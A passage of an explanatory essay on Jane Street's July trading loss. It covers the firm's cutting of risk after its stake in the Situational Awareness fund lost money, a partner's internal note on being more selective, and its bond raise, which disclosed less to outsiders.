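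The extraordinary second quarter helps explain the loss. Wallstreetcn's *“AI股神”爆仓拖累，Jane Street7月巨亏150亿，十年来首次单月亏损！* cites a Reuters report on an internal memo in which Jane Street said it had lost largely on the same trades that had done so well in the spring. Its investment in Situational Awareness had also grown because the fund performed strongly in the first half of the year. A firm can therefore have more at risk after a run of gains without deciding to take more risk.

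Jane Street then cut its risk, even though its trading capital had grown a lot since January. In an internal note that Bloomberg quotes, Turner Batty, a partner, wrote that the firm had closed a significant portion of its risk in the areas where it had lost money and reduced risk in other strategies. He wrote that the recent losses had "caused us to locally be more selective about risk". He added that the firm had kept improving its short-term strategies and that short-term trading seemed more profitable than ever.

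This is clear evidence that a firm whose owners have their own money at stake adjusts its risk after a market loss. It is weaker evidence about malfunctions, because Jane Street could see which positions had lost money and sell them, while a firm can't fix a software fault it hasn't found. Batty's explanation also suggests that recent losses strongly influence such decisions. If firms judge malfunctions the same way, they will give the least attention to the kind that hasn't happened recently.

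Jane Street's lenders reacted very differently from Knight's customers. The firm told investors about the loss while raising $14.6 billion to replace older debt, and Pimco, Capital Group and Fidelity still bought its bonds. The new bonds moved more of its debt into private markets. According to Wallstreetcn, the firm was willing to pay noticeably more interest in return for disclosing less, so outsiders will find it harder to learn how it handles its next loss.
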